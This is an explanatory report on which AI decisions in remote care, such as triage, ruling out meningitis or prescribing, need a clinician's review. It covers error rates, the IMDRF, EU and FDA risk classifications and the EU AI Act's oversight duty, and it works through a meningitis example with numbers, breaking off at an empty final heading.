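# Which diagnostic decisions in telemedicine should not be left to AI without a clinician's review

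## What AI decides in remote care, and what makes an error dangerous

Telemedicine is medical care by phone, video, text or app, with no clinician physically examining the patient. Software now does part of the clinical work. Symptom checkers and virtual triage tools question patients and sort them into routine, urgent and emergency care, a use that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists among AI's current and emerging roles. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients with urgent concerns at a primary care practice talked to AMIE, a conversational Google system that took their history and offered possible diagnoses while a human supervisor followed in real time. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*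 (2026), a Utah company announced that the state had authorised its pilot of prescribing by AI.

An ordinary remote visit involves more than two kinds of decision, and some are hard to classify under the common rule that software may handle triage but not autonomous diagnosis. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where, without settling what the illness is. Diagnosis is autonomous when people act on the software's diagnosis before any clinician has looked at the case.

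### One fever, step by step

Suppose a two-year-old has run a fever since the morning, and her parents open a telemedicine app in the evening.

The visit starts with the history, including how long the patient has had a fever, whether she is drinking and whether she has a rash. Every later decision depends on these answers. In *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters*, Payne, Clarke and colleagues (2023) analysed 95 safety incidents from British primary care, all involving human staff. In one, whose details the researchers altered for privacy, a doctor phoned about a 16-year-old girl with five days of fever, shaking and lethargy. The doctor spoke only to her older sister and advised rest for probable glandular fever. The girl died in the emergency department of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers highlight the doctor's failure to ask why the girl could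 not come to the phone.

The next decision is how urgently the patient needs care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes England's clinical guidelines, uses a "traffic light" system to sort feverish children under five. A child with even one red feature, such as mottled skin, a weak cry or a stiff neck, should see a professional face to face within two hours, or needs an ambulance if her life is in immediate danger. A child with amber features, such as poor feeding or a dry mouth, also needs a face-to-face assessment, but the clinician on the phone decides how soon. A child with only green features can stay at home. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than she needs.

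The software then names an illness, such as a viral infection, and in doing so may also rule out others. "Probably viral" is a working label that can be corrected the next day, but once the software decides that the child does not have a disease, nobody plans a further check for it. Ruling out bacterial meningitis remotely is risky because, as NICE warns, the classic signs are often absent in infants.

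The software may also order a test, perhaps of the child's urine, which postpones the diagnosis until better information arrives. A needless test mostly wastes money and causes worry, but failing to order a necessary one can leave an infection untreated. Prescribing comes after testing. NICE tells practitioners without paediatric training not to give oral antibiotics to a child whose fever has no apparent source, and an app that prescribed them anyway would have moved from diagnosis to treatment.

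Last, a person or an AI system closes the case. Good practice is to leave the patient with a safety net, which can be a list of warning symptoms, a follow-up at a fixed time, or direct access to another service. Payne and colleagues found the safety net inadequate in many of the incidents they studied.

Most of these steps are easy to classify. Judging urgency is triage; naming a condition, ruling one out and choosing tests are diagnosis; prescribing is treatment. Closing the case is harder to classify because it can involve both triage and diagnosis. A system that tells the parents to keep the child at home has given triage advice, but the advice is safe only if she does not have sepsis, pneumonia or meningitis. Without a safety net, the advice in effect rules out all three, even though no one has written down a diagnosis. A rule that allows AI to do "triage only" therefore also allows some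 of the diagnostic decisions it was meant to prevent.

Scoring only the final diagnosis also hides most of the decisions that lead to it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 cardiology admissions to a Chinese hospital, gave seven AI systems only the evidence available at each point, and had every decision rated for the harm it could have done. Among the case paths that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included a decision with moderate or severe potential harm. Most failures were omissions of urgent actions or conclusions drawn too early. The cases were all hospital patients, and the ratings concern foreseeable harm, since no patient received the systems' care. The percentage will not carry over to a fever visit by app, but there too an acceptable diagnosis can follow a dangerous decision, which is why each decision needs to be judged separately.

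### What a remote visit lacks

NICE describes remote assessment as "largely an interpretation of symptoms rather than physical signs". In its guideline, it asks clinicians to record temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and capillary refill time (how fast colour returns to skin after pressure) in every feverish child. Parents can usually take the temperature, but the other measurements need a trained person or a device. Devices can also be inaccurate, and some pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, overestimate it in people with dark skin.

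In practice, the measurements are often missing from telemedicine visits. *The Impact of Telemedicine Visits on the Controlling High Blood Pressure* reports that in 2020, staff at one American academic medical centre recorded the blood pressure of patients with hypertension in 93% of in-person visits and 15% of telemedicine visits.

Video and photographs show some of what a phone call misses. A doctor told Payne's team about a father who played down his child's illness, but video showed that the child looked very poorly and that the skin was sucking in between the ribs with each breath. In another case, parents sent photographs of a baby who turned a funny colour when feeding. The reviewing clinician could not see the blueness on the baby's dark skin, and the baby turned out to have a serious heart defect.

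The medical record is often incomplete as well. A family doctor has the child's notes, but a stand-alone app may have only what the parents type, which may leave out a hospital admission last month or a drug that weakens the immune system.

None of this makes remote care dangerous on average. Payne and colleagues searched several years of national complaints and claims and found fewer than 100 incidents. In *Treatment and Follow-up Care Associated With Patient-Scheduled Primary Care Telemedicine*, Reed, Huang and colleagues (2021) followed 1.13 million patients of a large American health system and found no significant difference in emergency visits or hospital stays in the week after remote and in-person appointments. Those patients chose the type of visit and saw doctors they already had a relationship with, which are easier conditions than an app assessing a new patient. Still, although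 most fevers pass whatever anyone decides, a wrong decision is dangerous in the few that do not.

### Measuring a test's errors

Three numbers measure how well a test finds those few. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease.

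NICE's traffic light system is a checklist that doesn't use AI, but it does the same job as a triage system. Clark, Cannings-John and colleagues tested it in *Accuracy of the NICE traffic light system in children* (2022). They applied it to the records of 6,703 unwell children under five who had seen a family doctor, then checked which children were admitted to hospital with a serious illness within seven days.

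| | Seriously ill | Not seriously ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 2,106 | 2,116 |
| Amber or green | 7 | 4,580 | 4,587 |
| Total | 17 | 6,686 | 6,703 |

Of the 17 children with a serious illness, 10 were rated red, a sensitivity of 58.8%. Of the 6,686 without one, 4,580 were not rated red, a specificity of 68.5%. The positive predictive value was 0.5%, because only 10 of the 2,116 children rated red had a serious illness, or about one for every 210 who did not.

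The positive predictive value depends heavily on how rare the illness is. If 10% of the children were seriously ill instead of 0.3%, as might happen in a specialist clinic, it would be about 17% with the same sensitivity and specificity. A system that did well on hospital cases can therefore produce mostly false alarms among the general public.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If amber also counts as a warning, the checklist catches all 17 ill children but clears only 383 of the 6,686 healthy ones. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing a threshold, because a rule that sent every child home would be right 99.7% of the time and miss every serious illness.

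With only 17 ill children, the true sensitivity of red could be anywhere from 33% to 82%. The records also omitted some red signs, such as neck stiffness, that might have identified more of the ill children. But a doctor saw these children in person, and an app would have had less information.

### Four properties of an error

The table gives every miss the same weight, but how dangerous an error is depends on four things: how severe the harm is, how fast it comes, whether it can be undone, and how likely a later step is to catch the error. Missed bacterial meningitis, which can kill within a day, is dangerous on all four counts. Chemotherapy after a false cancer finding is also a grave and partly irreversible harm, but it normally comes after several appointments at which somebody could notice the mistake.

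Similar lists exist elsewhere in medicine. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, would limit the authority of machines that physically handle patients according to how recoverable the machines' failures are. They call a failure recoverable if people can detect it, interrupt it, and reverse it or make up for it, and if its consequences stay bounded. Hospitals have long used a cruder tool, failure modes and effects analysis. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* version, a team lists every step of a process and scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood, detection and severity. Wichita State University's *I FMEA Scoring Sheet* multiplies the three scores into one risk number.

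The multiplication can be misleading when the scores are only ranks. A fatal but rare error (severity 10, likelihood 1) gets the same product as a trivial and frequent one (severity 1, likelihood 10). It is better to use actual chances and an actual measure of harm:

expected harm = chance of error × chance that nobody catches it in time × size of the harm

Severity and irreversibility increase the last term, while speed and the lack of a later check increase the middle one.

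A clinician's review is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than waiting for it causes. In a hypothetical example, software errs in 2% of cases, all later steps would miss half of those errors, and a reviewer would catch 70% of that half. Review then protects 7 patients in 1,000. If each of those errors would cause a rash lasting ten days, review prevents 70 days of discomfort but isn't worthwhile if all 1,000 patients must wait an extra day for relief. If each would cause a death that takes away thirty years of life, review saves more than 76,000 days of life for the same 1,000 days of waiting, so it is clearly worthwhile.

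The same software, assessing the same child, may need a clinician's review for one answer and be better without it for another. If the app finds a red feature in the two-year-old, holding back the advice to go to hospital until a clinician is free would delay care for the sickest children. This advice is an escalation, which hands the case to a clinician or to emergency care instead of deciding it. The usual error is an unnecessary trip to hospital. The 2,106 false reds show that these trips add up, but a doctor at the hospital soon corrects each error. When the advice is to stay at home, a few minutes' wait for review does little harm, and if the advice is wrong, there may be no later step to correct it.

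### When the clinician looks

Clinicians can review an AI's decisions in three ways. In prior review, a clinician checks each case before the AI's decision takes effect. In retrospective review, a clinician checks every case soon afterwards. In sampled review, a clinician checks only a fraction of cases, also afterwards.

Only prior review can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Retrospective review still protects the patient if the harm is slow and reversible. A doctor who reads the file the next morning can cancel a needless course of tablets, but may be too late to help a patient with sepsis. Sampled review mainly checks the system, which benefits later patients. If one case in 1,000 contains a grave error and a reviewer samples 100 of them, there is a nine-in-ten chance that the reviewer never sees it.

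Programmes can move from one kind of review to another. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a prescription-renewal pilot in Utah in which physicians verify an initial batch in each drug class beforehand and later review a random sample of about 10%. Draft legislation that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted on November 24, 2026 defines review more strictly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" in the draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Sampling, checking afterwards and checking only that the paperwork is filled in do not count. Neither does treating a clinician's silence as approval, or review by someone who has too many cases,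 or too little time or information, to judge each one.

A finer scale appeared the same day in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR). Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy, which look roughly like this for the feverish child:

| Level | Name | In the fever visit |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software shows a clinician the list of warning signs |
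| A1 | Advisory decision support | It suggests a viral infection and a urine test; the clinician decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, which goes out only after a clinician approves it for this child |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It sends the order itself, within preset limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It follows the child for days and changes the plan as readings come in |

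The most important line here is between A2 and A3. Up to A2, a human authorises each action for each patient. From A3 on, the software acts without that authorisation, and any review happens afterwards or covers only a sample of cases. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise puts its critical transition between advice and delegated execution. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes that AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and only support clinicians on the rest, arguing that people and machines tend to make different mistakes.

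Liu and Liu classify each action in an app's workflow separately, so one app can be at A1 for antibiotics and at A3 for closing cases. Their levels describe who authorises an action, not how much damage it can do. An automatic appointment reminder, for example, is delegated but nearly harmless. Regulators' risk classes, by contrast, sort medical software partly by the harm it could cause. The two approaches have not yet been fully combined, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should grow with autonomy. One review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, would place human oversight before any high-consequence or irreversible action.

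In remote care, the patient or a parent often carries out the decision. Advice such as "Keep her at home tonight" therefore takes effect when the parents read it. If no clinician has checked it by then, it belongs with the delegated actions at A3, even though it can look like mere information because it involves no order or prescription.

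## How regulators sort medical software by risk

Device regulators began sorting medical software by its potential harm years before language models could hold a consultation. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary international group of regulators, published a grid for doing this. The EU later based its own rule on the grid, while the United States took a different approach.

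### The 2014 grid

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), usually known by its document number, N12, sorts programs by two features of their intended use: the patient's condition and the output's role in the patient's care.

A condition is critical if accurate or fast diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if a mistake could lead to a needless biopsy or irreversible long-term harm, but the illness progresses slowly enough for the user to notice a wrong recommendation. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

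Software counts as treating or diagnosing if someone will act on its output immediately or soon. It counts as driving care if its output guides the next test or treatment. IMDRF puts triage in this category, along with spotting early signs of disease and helping a clinician make a diagnosis. Software counts as informing care if it only sets out options or gathers information, and nobody will act on its output in the near term.

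| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV software has the greatest impact on patients and category I the least. In IMDRF's examples, software that reads brain images in acute stroke is category IV, radiotherapy planning software is category III, an insulin dose calculator for people with diabetes is category II, and a program that stores blood pressure readings for a clinician to look at later is category I.

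IMDRF's examples of category IV software include software that analyses spinal fluid "to diagnose tuberculosis meningitis or viral meningitis in children". IMDRF's reasons are that the disease may be life-threatening and urgent, that children are fragile patients and that public health may suffer. This differs from telemedicine because a doctor has to take the fluid with a needle in the lower back, so somebody already suspects meningitis and has the child in front of them before the software runs. An app that concludes from a parent's typed answers that nobody needs to look for meningitis has much less information to use, and no doctor who already suspects the disease is involved.

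Two of the examples concern the same skin lesion. Software that maps the lesion's growth pattern and declares it malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the information a clinician uses to make the diagnosis, is in category III. The second type is in a lower category because a clinician takes part in the decision.

A product's category depends a good deal on how someone describes it. One of IMDRF's category I examples is a system that uses wearable sensors to detect a racing heart or signs of a respiratory infection in elderly patients with several chronic illnesses, and alerts caregivers. IMDRF treats this as only informing care. But by its own definitions, detecting early signs of disease counts as driving care, which would put the system in category II at least.

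If software covers several conditions, the most severe one decides its category, so a general symptom checker doesn't qualify for a low category just because most of its users have colds. If lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, IMDRF counts the condition as critical, which raises the category of much unsupervised telemedicine.

The rows of the grid reflect how severe, fast and irreversible the harm may be, but give little indication of whether a later step would catch the error. IMDRF lists how heavily users rely on the software's output, and how well they can detect errors in it, among the factors that affect safety, but it assigns the category using only the grid's two features.

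### What the 2025 document added

In January 2025 the IMDRF supplemented the grid with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81), which gives makers and regulators a longer list of features to describe. These include who uses the software, how early in the patient's care it acts, whether it creates a single point of failure, and how autonomous it is. N81 leaves the grid in place and sets no categories of its own.

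N81 lists four degrees of software autonomy. Non-autonomous software helps a user who makes the decision. Supervised software affects care without anyone's approval, but a person watches it and can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone on only some results, for instance by filtering out normal findings and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. Fully autonomous software affects the next clinical step with no user involved.

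Conditional autonomy can leave some patients without a clinician's review, as IMDRF's worked example shows. A program searches health records for people with prediabetes, an early warning of diabetes. Clinicians review everyone who scores above a threshold but aren't told about the patients below it. IMDRF notes that for those patients there may be no decision at all. It still rates the risk as fairly low, because prediabetes develops slowly and routine care offers other chances to find it. The same design would be far more dangerous for feverish children, because clinicians would review only the children the program flagged, and those it missed would be sent home.

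Because experts don't agree on how to estimate the probability that software fails, IMDRF also says in the document that it can help to set that probability to 1 and estimate the rest of the risk from other factors. In the formula for expected harm, products then differ only in the chance of catching an error and the size of the harm. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but it cannot show whether a particular product is accurate enough to work alone.

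IMDRF does not assume that adding a clinician always makes software safer. In another example, a program shows trends from a heart-failure patient's wearable monitor. A clinician who also sees the data can interpret them better than the patient, but the program must then convey the information properly to two very different readers.

### Europe's Rule 11

In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Separate provisions cover software that monitors the body, and all other software is class I.

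The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, explains how to apply the rule in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), revised in June 2025. The guidance, which is not legally binding, maps IMDRF's category IV to class III, category III to class IIb, and categories I and II to class IIa. A telemedicine system that only transfers and displays information is not a medical device, but an added module that raises an alert when a reading crosses a threshold may be one.

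Two cancer examples are at opposite ends of this range. Software that analyses images to diagnose melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is class III. Software that ranks the available chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA mutation, which raises the risk of some cancers, is class IIa. A bad choice of chemotherapy can do irreversible harm, but MDCG puts this software in the lower class because the ranking goes to a healthcare professional and only informs the decision. That class is right only if the professional weighs the options instead of taking the first one on the list.

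Software that uses its own diagnostic results to adapt a patient's depression treatment by itself is class III under a separate rule for closed-loop systems, whereas software is class IIa if a specialist reviews its results and then decides on the therapy.

### The planned European changes

The European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules on 16 December 2025. Member states broadly welcome the plan but ask for further work, according to the Council of the EU's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación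 de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The member states now have a position too, and TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that this position would mean fewer independent checks. The existing Rule 11 applies until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text and it takes effect.

The proposed Rule 11 follows the 2014 grid more closely. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aim was to match clinical risk and avoid putting software in a high class when it has little effect on patients. She also found it "very complicated to take a matrix and try to turn it into words", and interpretations of the draft differ. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all medical software to stay in at least class IIa, while the law firm Crowell & Moring expects lower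 classes and less outside review in some cases.

The disagreement is over a few words, which COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) quotes in full. The draft makes class I the default but assigns class IIa to output intended for a disease "in a non-serious situation". If this wording covers every kind of output, as COCIR fears, nothing is left for class I. If it covers only software that treats or diagnoses, as in the grid, then software that drives or informs care for minor conditions drops to class I. Makers could then certify that software themselves, whereas an independent "notified body" must assess anything in a higher class.

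COCIR, the trade association of the medical imaging and health IT industries, would rather classify software by whether a health professional oversees it:

| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| With professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

COCIR's proposal to lower the risk class of software under clinical oversight comes closer than the other schemes to addressing when a clinician must review an output. COCIR argues that inspectors can check whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it and can reject it, whereas a manufacturer can avoid the word "drives" by writing "informs" on the label. The argument about labels is good, but COCIR represents companies that would gain from the change, and the reduction is large. Software that diagnoses a critical disease would fall from class III to class IIa.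 COCIR also counts a professional's monitoring of the product's performance over time as oversight, which could mean reviewing only a sample of outputs. Only review before anyone acts on an output would justify so large a reduction.

### The AI Act's oversight duty

The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or the evidence), disregard or override an output, and stop the system.

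The duty does not require anyone to approve each output. Under the same article, two competent people must generally confirm a remote biometric identification before anybody acts on it, but there is no equivalent rule for a diagnosis.

The duty of human oversight does not yet apply to medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that the Digital Omnibus amendments, which postpone the high-risk obligations for AI in regulated products, are now in force. For medical devices, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. The revision of the device rules may change the obligations again before then. The Commission wants to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices so that makers face one set of rules instead of two, and the Council of the EU records that several member states support this. Some of them also want to change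 the powers for setting AI requirements within the device rules. Those requirements will determine whether medical devices remain subject to a duty of human oversight.

### The American line between clinicians and patients

In the United States, much depends on who reads the output. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software has not counted as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate it. The software must meet four conditions:

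- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without having to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026 guidance. It had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules merely because software recommends a single option, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

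The exemption doesn't cover software that gives medical recommendations to patients, however good the advice, because patients are not health professionals. Suppose a program takes a written description of a rash and lists possible causes with its reasons. It may be exempt if it shows the list to a doctor, but it is a device if it sends the same list to the patient as a diagnosis. The distinction makes sense because a doctor can often spot a bad reason that a patient would usually miss.

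Still, the line determines only which products the FDA regulates. The agency can authorise software for patients, and it can choose not to enforce the rules against products it considers low-risk. For software exempt from regulation, the law requires that a clinician be able to check the reasoning, but not that the clinician actually check it.

### Five remote decisions in the grid

The table below applies the 2014 grid to five telemedicine decisions. The third column shows the result when an app deals with the patient or parent without a professional, and the fourth shows the result when a clinician makes the decision with the software's help.

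| Decision | Condition | App alone | Helping a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| How urgently a feverish two-year-old needs care | Critical | III | III |
| A feverish child does not have meningitis | Critical | IV | III |
| A mole is malignant or benign | Critical | IV | III |
| Spots on a teenager's face are acne | Non-serious | II | I |
| Renewing a drug for high blood pressure | Serious | IV | II |

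The mole row is based on IMDRF's examples, and the other rows are based on its definitions. Fever advice is in category III in both columns because triage counts as driving care no matter who receives it. High blood pressure does irreversible damage over years but rarely within days, so it is classed as serious rather than critical. An app that renews a blood pressure drug without professional support still goes in category IV because of the provision on lay users.

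Ranking triage below renewals looks wrong. A mistaken renewal can be dangerous, but if the patient is stable there is often time to notice and correct it, whereas a child with sepsis may die by morning if an app advises staying at home. Triage gets a lower category on the assumption that a next step will follow, which is true of "Go to hospital". But "Stay at home", given without a safety net, in effect rules out meningitis, so it belongs in category IV with the decision in the second row. A maker who calls the product a triage tool would get category III for both answers.

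The risk category of an app that diagnoses acne depends on how serious a regulator considers the condition. Mild acne is non-serious, so an app that diagnoses it is category II. Severe acne can leave permanent scars, and if a regulator therefore calls it serious, the provision on lay users makes it critical and moves the same app to category IV. In Europe, the guidance puts the app for mild acne in class IIa whether or not a clinician takes part, while a class III product normally needs a clinical investigation.

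### More evidence or a clinician's review

A high risk class mainly means that the maker has more to prove. According to COCIR, the class determines how closely a notified body examines the technical file, how often the maker must report, and whether a clinical investigation is necessary. IMDRF says that its categories do not by themselves imply any regulatory controls. None of this requires a clinic to have a doctor read each result.

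The schemes take account of the clinician's role, as the skin lesion, the depression software and the FDA's exemption show. But the maker first decides what part a clinician will play and writes it into the product's intended purpose, and the product is then classed on that basis. A company can remove the clinician if it accepts a higher class and produces the evidence. Regulators have already authorised some eye tests on those terms. Laws that forbid AI diagnosis altogether are separate from these classes.

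It can reasonably be argued that strong trial evidence would protect patients better than a compulsory clinician's review, which might only add delay if the software has been shown to miss fewer illnesses than clinicians do. For a narrow test with one question and a standard input, a trial can come close to settling whether review is needed. A general fever app is harder to assess because it has to handle thousands of combinations of symptoms, and the deadly ones are so rare that even a large trial may include very few, as happened in the study of NICE's traffic light system.

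Regulators also assign a risk class to a whole product, or at best to one of its functions. An app therefore has the same class whether it sends a child to hospital or keeps the child at home, although the decision to keep a child at home needs a clinician's review far more.

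## Meningitis: a missed diagnosis that can kill within a day

Bacterial meningitis is an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. One of the bacteria that cause it, the meningococcus, can also invade the blood and cause sepsis, and doctors call both illnesses meningococcal disease. These infections are now rare in Britain because of vaccines, but they can still kill a healthy person within a day. During an outbreak in Kent in March 2026, an 18-year-old died one day after her first symptoms (Shead, *Family of teen who died in outbreak call for improved MenB vaccine*, 2026).

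Software that assesses feverish patients will therefore meet very few cases, and it will often meet them early, when they look like flu.

### From first fever to shock

In children, meningococcal disease typically develops in this order:

| Hours since the first symptom | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Fever, tiredness and vomiting, as in many viral infections |
| About 8 | Leg pain, cold hands and feet, or an odd skin colour |
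| 13 to 22 | The classic signs: a rash of bleeding under the skin, a stiff neck, drowsiness or confusion |
| About 19 | Admission to hospital |
| By 24 | The child may be close to death |

The times vary considerably from child to child, and the classic signs do not always appear. According to the review *Invasive Meningococcal Disease in the Vaccine Era*, up to 20% of children with the disease have no rash or only a non-specific one.

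The signs that appear at around eight hours are the most useful for remote care, because a parent can feel a child's hands or ask about leg pain. About 72% of children with the disease have at least one of these signs. But harmless fevers can also cause cold hands and aching legs, so the signs raise suspicion but can't confirm the diagnosis.

A child can also seem well while the infection spreads. Ninis, a London paediatrician, warns that children with septicaemia (blood poisoning) stay alert until late in the illness. The case report *Fulminant serogroup B meningococcemia in an adolescent* describes a 12-year-old boy in China whose clinic treated his fever as viral. About eight hours after the fever began, purple spots appeared on his neck and legs. When he reached a county emergency department, he was alert and his circulation was stable. The doctors there diagnosed a stomach upset with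 a benign rash, but seven hours later he was in intensive care.

Those doctors saw the boy in person, and missed diagnoses are common even then. Doctors fail to identify about half of children with meningococcal disease at the first contact, according to Haj-Hassan, Mayon-White and colleagues. Of the 126 children with the disease in *Who spots the spots?*, 60 had seen a doctor in the 48 hours before admission and had not been sent to hospital. Five hours into the illness, there may be no specific signs to find. A second assessment a few hours later can then do more good than a more thorough first one, but a family that believes the first was final may not ask for another.

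### What a delay costs

Eisen, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *Longer than 2 hours to antibiotics is associated with doubling of mortality*, pooled the records of 659 adults with bacterial meningitis. The odds of dying were 2.29 times as high for patients who received antibiotics more than two hours after reaching hospital as for those treated sooner, after adjustment for other differences between them (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.09). When antibiotics were delayed more than three hours, the odds of neurological impairment were 1.79 times as high.

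The researchers also estimated how the risks grow with delay. With immediate treatment, the chance of death was 11.5% and the chance of neurological impairment was 27.8%. After twelve hours without effective antibiotics, the chances were 46.7% and 48.1%. The twelve-hour figures are uncertain, and the chance of death could be from 27% to 66%.

These comparisons are observational because it would be unethical to assign patients to late treatment. Patients whose illness was hard to recognise may have differed in other ways that affected their survival. The study also measured time only from arrival at the hospital, so it did not count hours lost at home. But the infection progresses at home too, and an app's mistaken reassurance can easily delay treatment by a whole night.

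England's current guideline, NICE's *Meningitis (bacterial) and meningococcal disease* (2024), tells clinicians to transfer patients to hospital as an emergency as soon as they suspect either illness, and not to delay the transfer to give antibiotics first.

### What a remote system cannot examine

NICE's "red flag combination" for bacterial meningitis is fever, headache, neck stiffness and an altered level of consciousness or thinking. A clinician tests for neck stiffness by gently bending the patient's head forward and feeling for resistance, which parents seldom do. In *Who spots the spots?*, parents had noticed a stiff neck in 14 children, whereas 57 had one on admission. Part of this gap arose because the illness had progressed by then. Parents did much better with visible signs. They were the first to spot the rash of tiny bleeding points in 92 cases, while doctors were first in 13.

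Even a perfect neck examination would miss many patients with meningitis. In *Second-year sentinel surveillance of bacterial meningitis in Jordan, Egypt, and Iraq*, 34.1% of patients with confirmed disease had a stiff neck, and 11.4% had the skin lesions that suggest meningococcal infection.

The rash is difficult to judge at a distance. A non-blanching rash keeps its colour when pressed with a glass, but a rash can blanch at first and stop later. NICE warns that it may be hard to see on brown, black or tanned skin, and asks clinicians to check the whole body, including under the nappy and the lining of the eyelids. On darker skin it may be visible only on the palms, the soles, the roof of the mouth or the inner eyelids, according to *The kent meningococcal outbreak 2026*. A parent's photograph of a child's chest would miss all of these places. An app can therefore act on a reported rash,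 but a report of no rash is weak evidence against meningococcal disease, and NICE tells clinicians not to rule the disease out on that ground alone.

Paracetamol can make both fever and an ill appearance harder to spot, so NICE advises clinicians to ask whether the patient has taken any. An app can include the same question, but it cannot determine how the patient would look without the drug.

To confirm meningitis, hospital doctors test the patient's spinal fluid, and nothing a caller describes can replace this test. *A systematic review of clinical guidelines* cites the European guideline's conclusion that no sign or symptom is present in all children with bacterial meningitis. A clinician on the phone has most of the same limits as the software, but can ask follow-up questions, listen to how the child sounds, and order an in-person examination.

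### A hundred thousand feverish callers

Suppose that 100,000 people with a fever contact a remote service and that 20 of them have bacterial meningitis or meningococcal disease. The numbers are invented, but they show what rarity does to a triage system. The developers can choose between two settings:

| | Moderate setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
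| Ill callers sent to hospital | 18 | 19.8 |
| Ill callers missed | 2 | 0.2 |
| Callers without the disease sent to hospital | 4,999 | 19,996 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.36% | 0.10% |

A miss rate of 0.2 means one missed patient in every 500,000 callers. In both columns, almost everyone who goes to hospital turns out not to have the disease, as would be true of any realistic system. Even the most alarming sign, a non-blanching rash with a fever, now usually has another cause. Before vaccination, up to 20% of British children with both symptoms had meningococcal disease, and the figure is now closer to 1%, according to Red Whale's *Bacterial meningitis and meningococcal disease*, a summary for family doctors.

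The cautious setting detects 1.8 more patients and sends 14,997 more people without the disease to hospital, or about 8,300 for each extra patient found. Each miss adds about 35 percentage points to the patient's chance of death if it delays treatment by twelve hours and the risks Eisen and colleagues estimated for adults in hospital apply to callers. Under these assumptions, the cautious setting prevents one death for roughly 24,000 extra hospital visits.

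Those visits mean an evening in a waiting room for families, and some children undergo blood tests or take antibiotics that they don't need. At two hours a visit, the extra visits take up 30,000 hours of staff time, and the crowding slows care for everyone else, including children with sepsis who came in by another route. But some of the children counted as false alarms will have pneumonia or another serious illness that the example leaves out, and for them the trip was worthwhile.

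The service can use both settings together. If they are thresholds on the same risk score, they divide the callers into three groups. About 5,000 score above the higher threshold and go to hospital at once. About 15,000 score between the two, and a clinician can talk to them within minutes; on average, 1.8 of them are ill. The remaining 80,000 score below both thresholds, and on average 0.2 of them are ill. Clinicians then speak to 15,000 people instead of the 95,000 the moderate setting would have kept at home.

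This works only if sensitivity really is 99%, which is hard to establish for such a rare disease. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 99%, a developer would need about 300 confirmed cases with no misses. At 20 cases per 100,000 callers, that would mean following up 1.5 million callers. Testing on recorded calls from past patients would be quicker, but the recordings would include only patients whose families phoned and whose illness a hospital later confirmed. Without such evidence, nobody knows how many ill callers are among the 80,000.

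### Sending in and sending home

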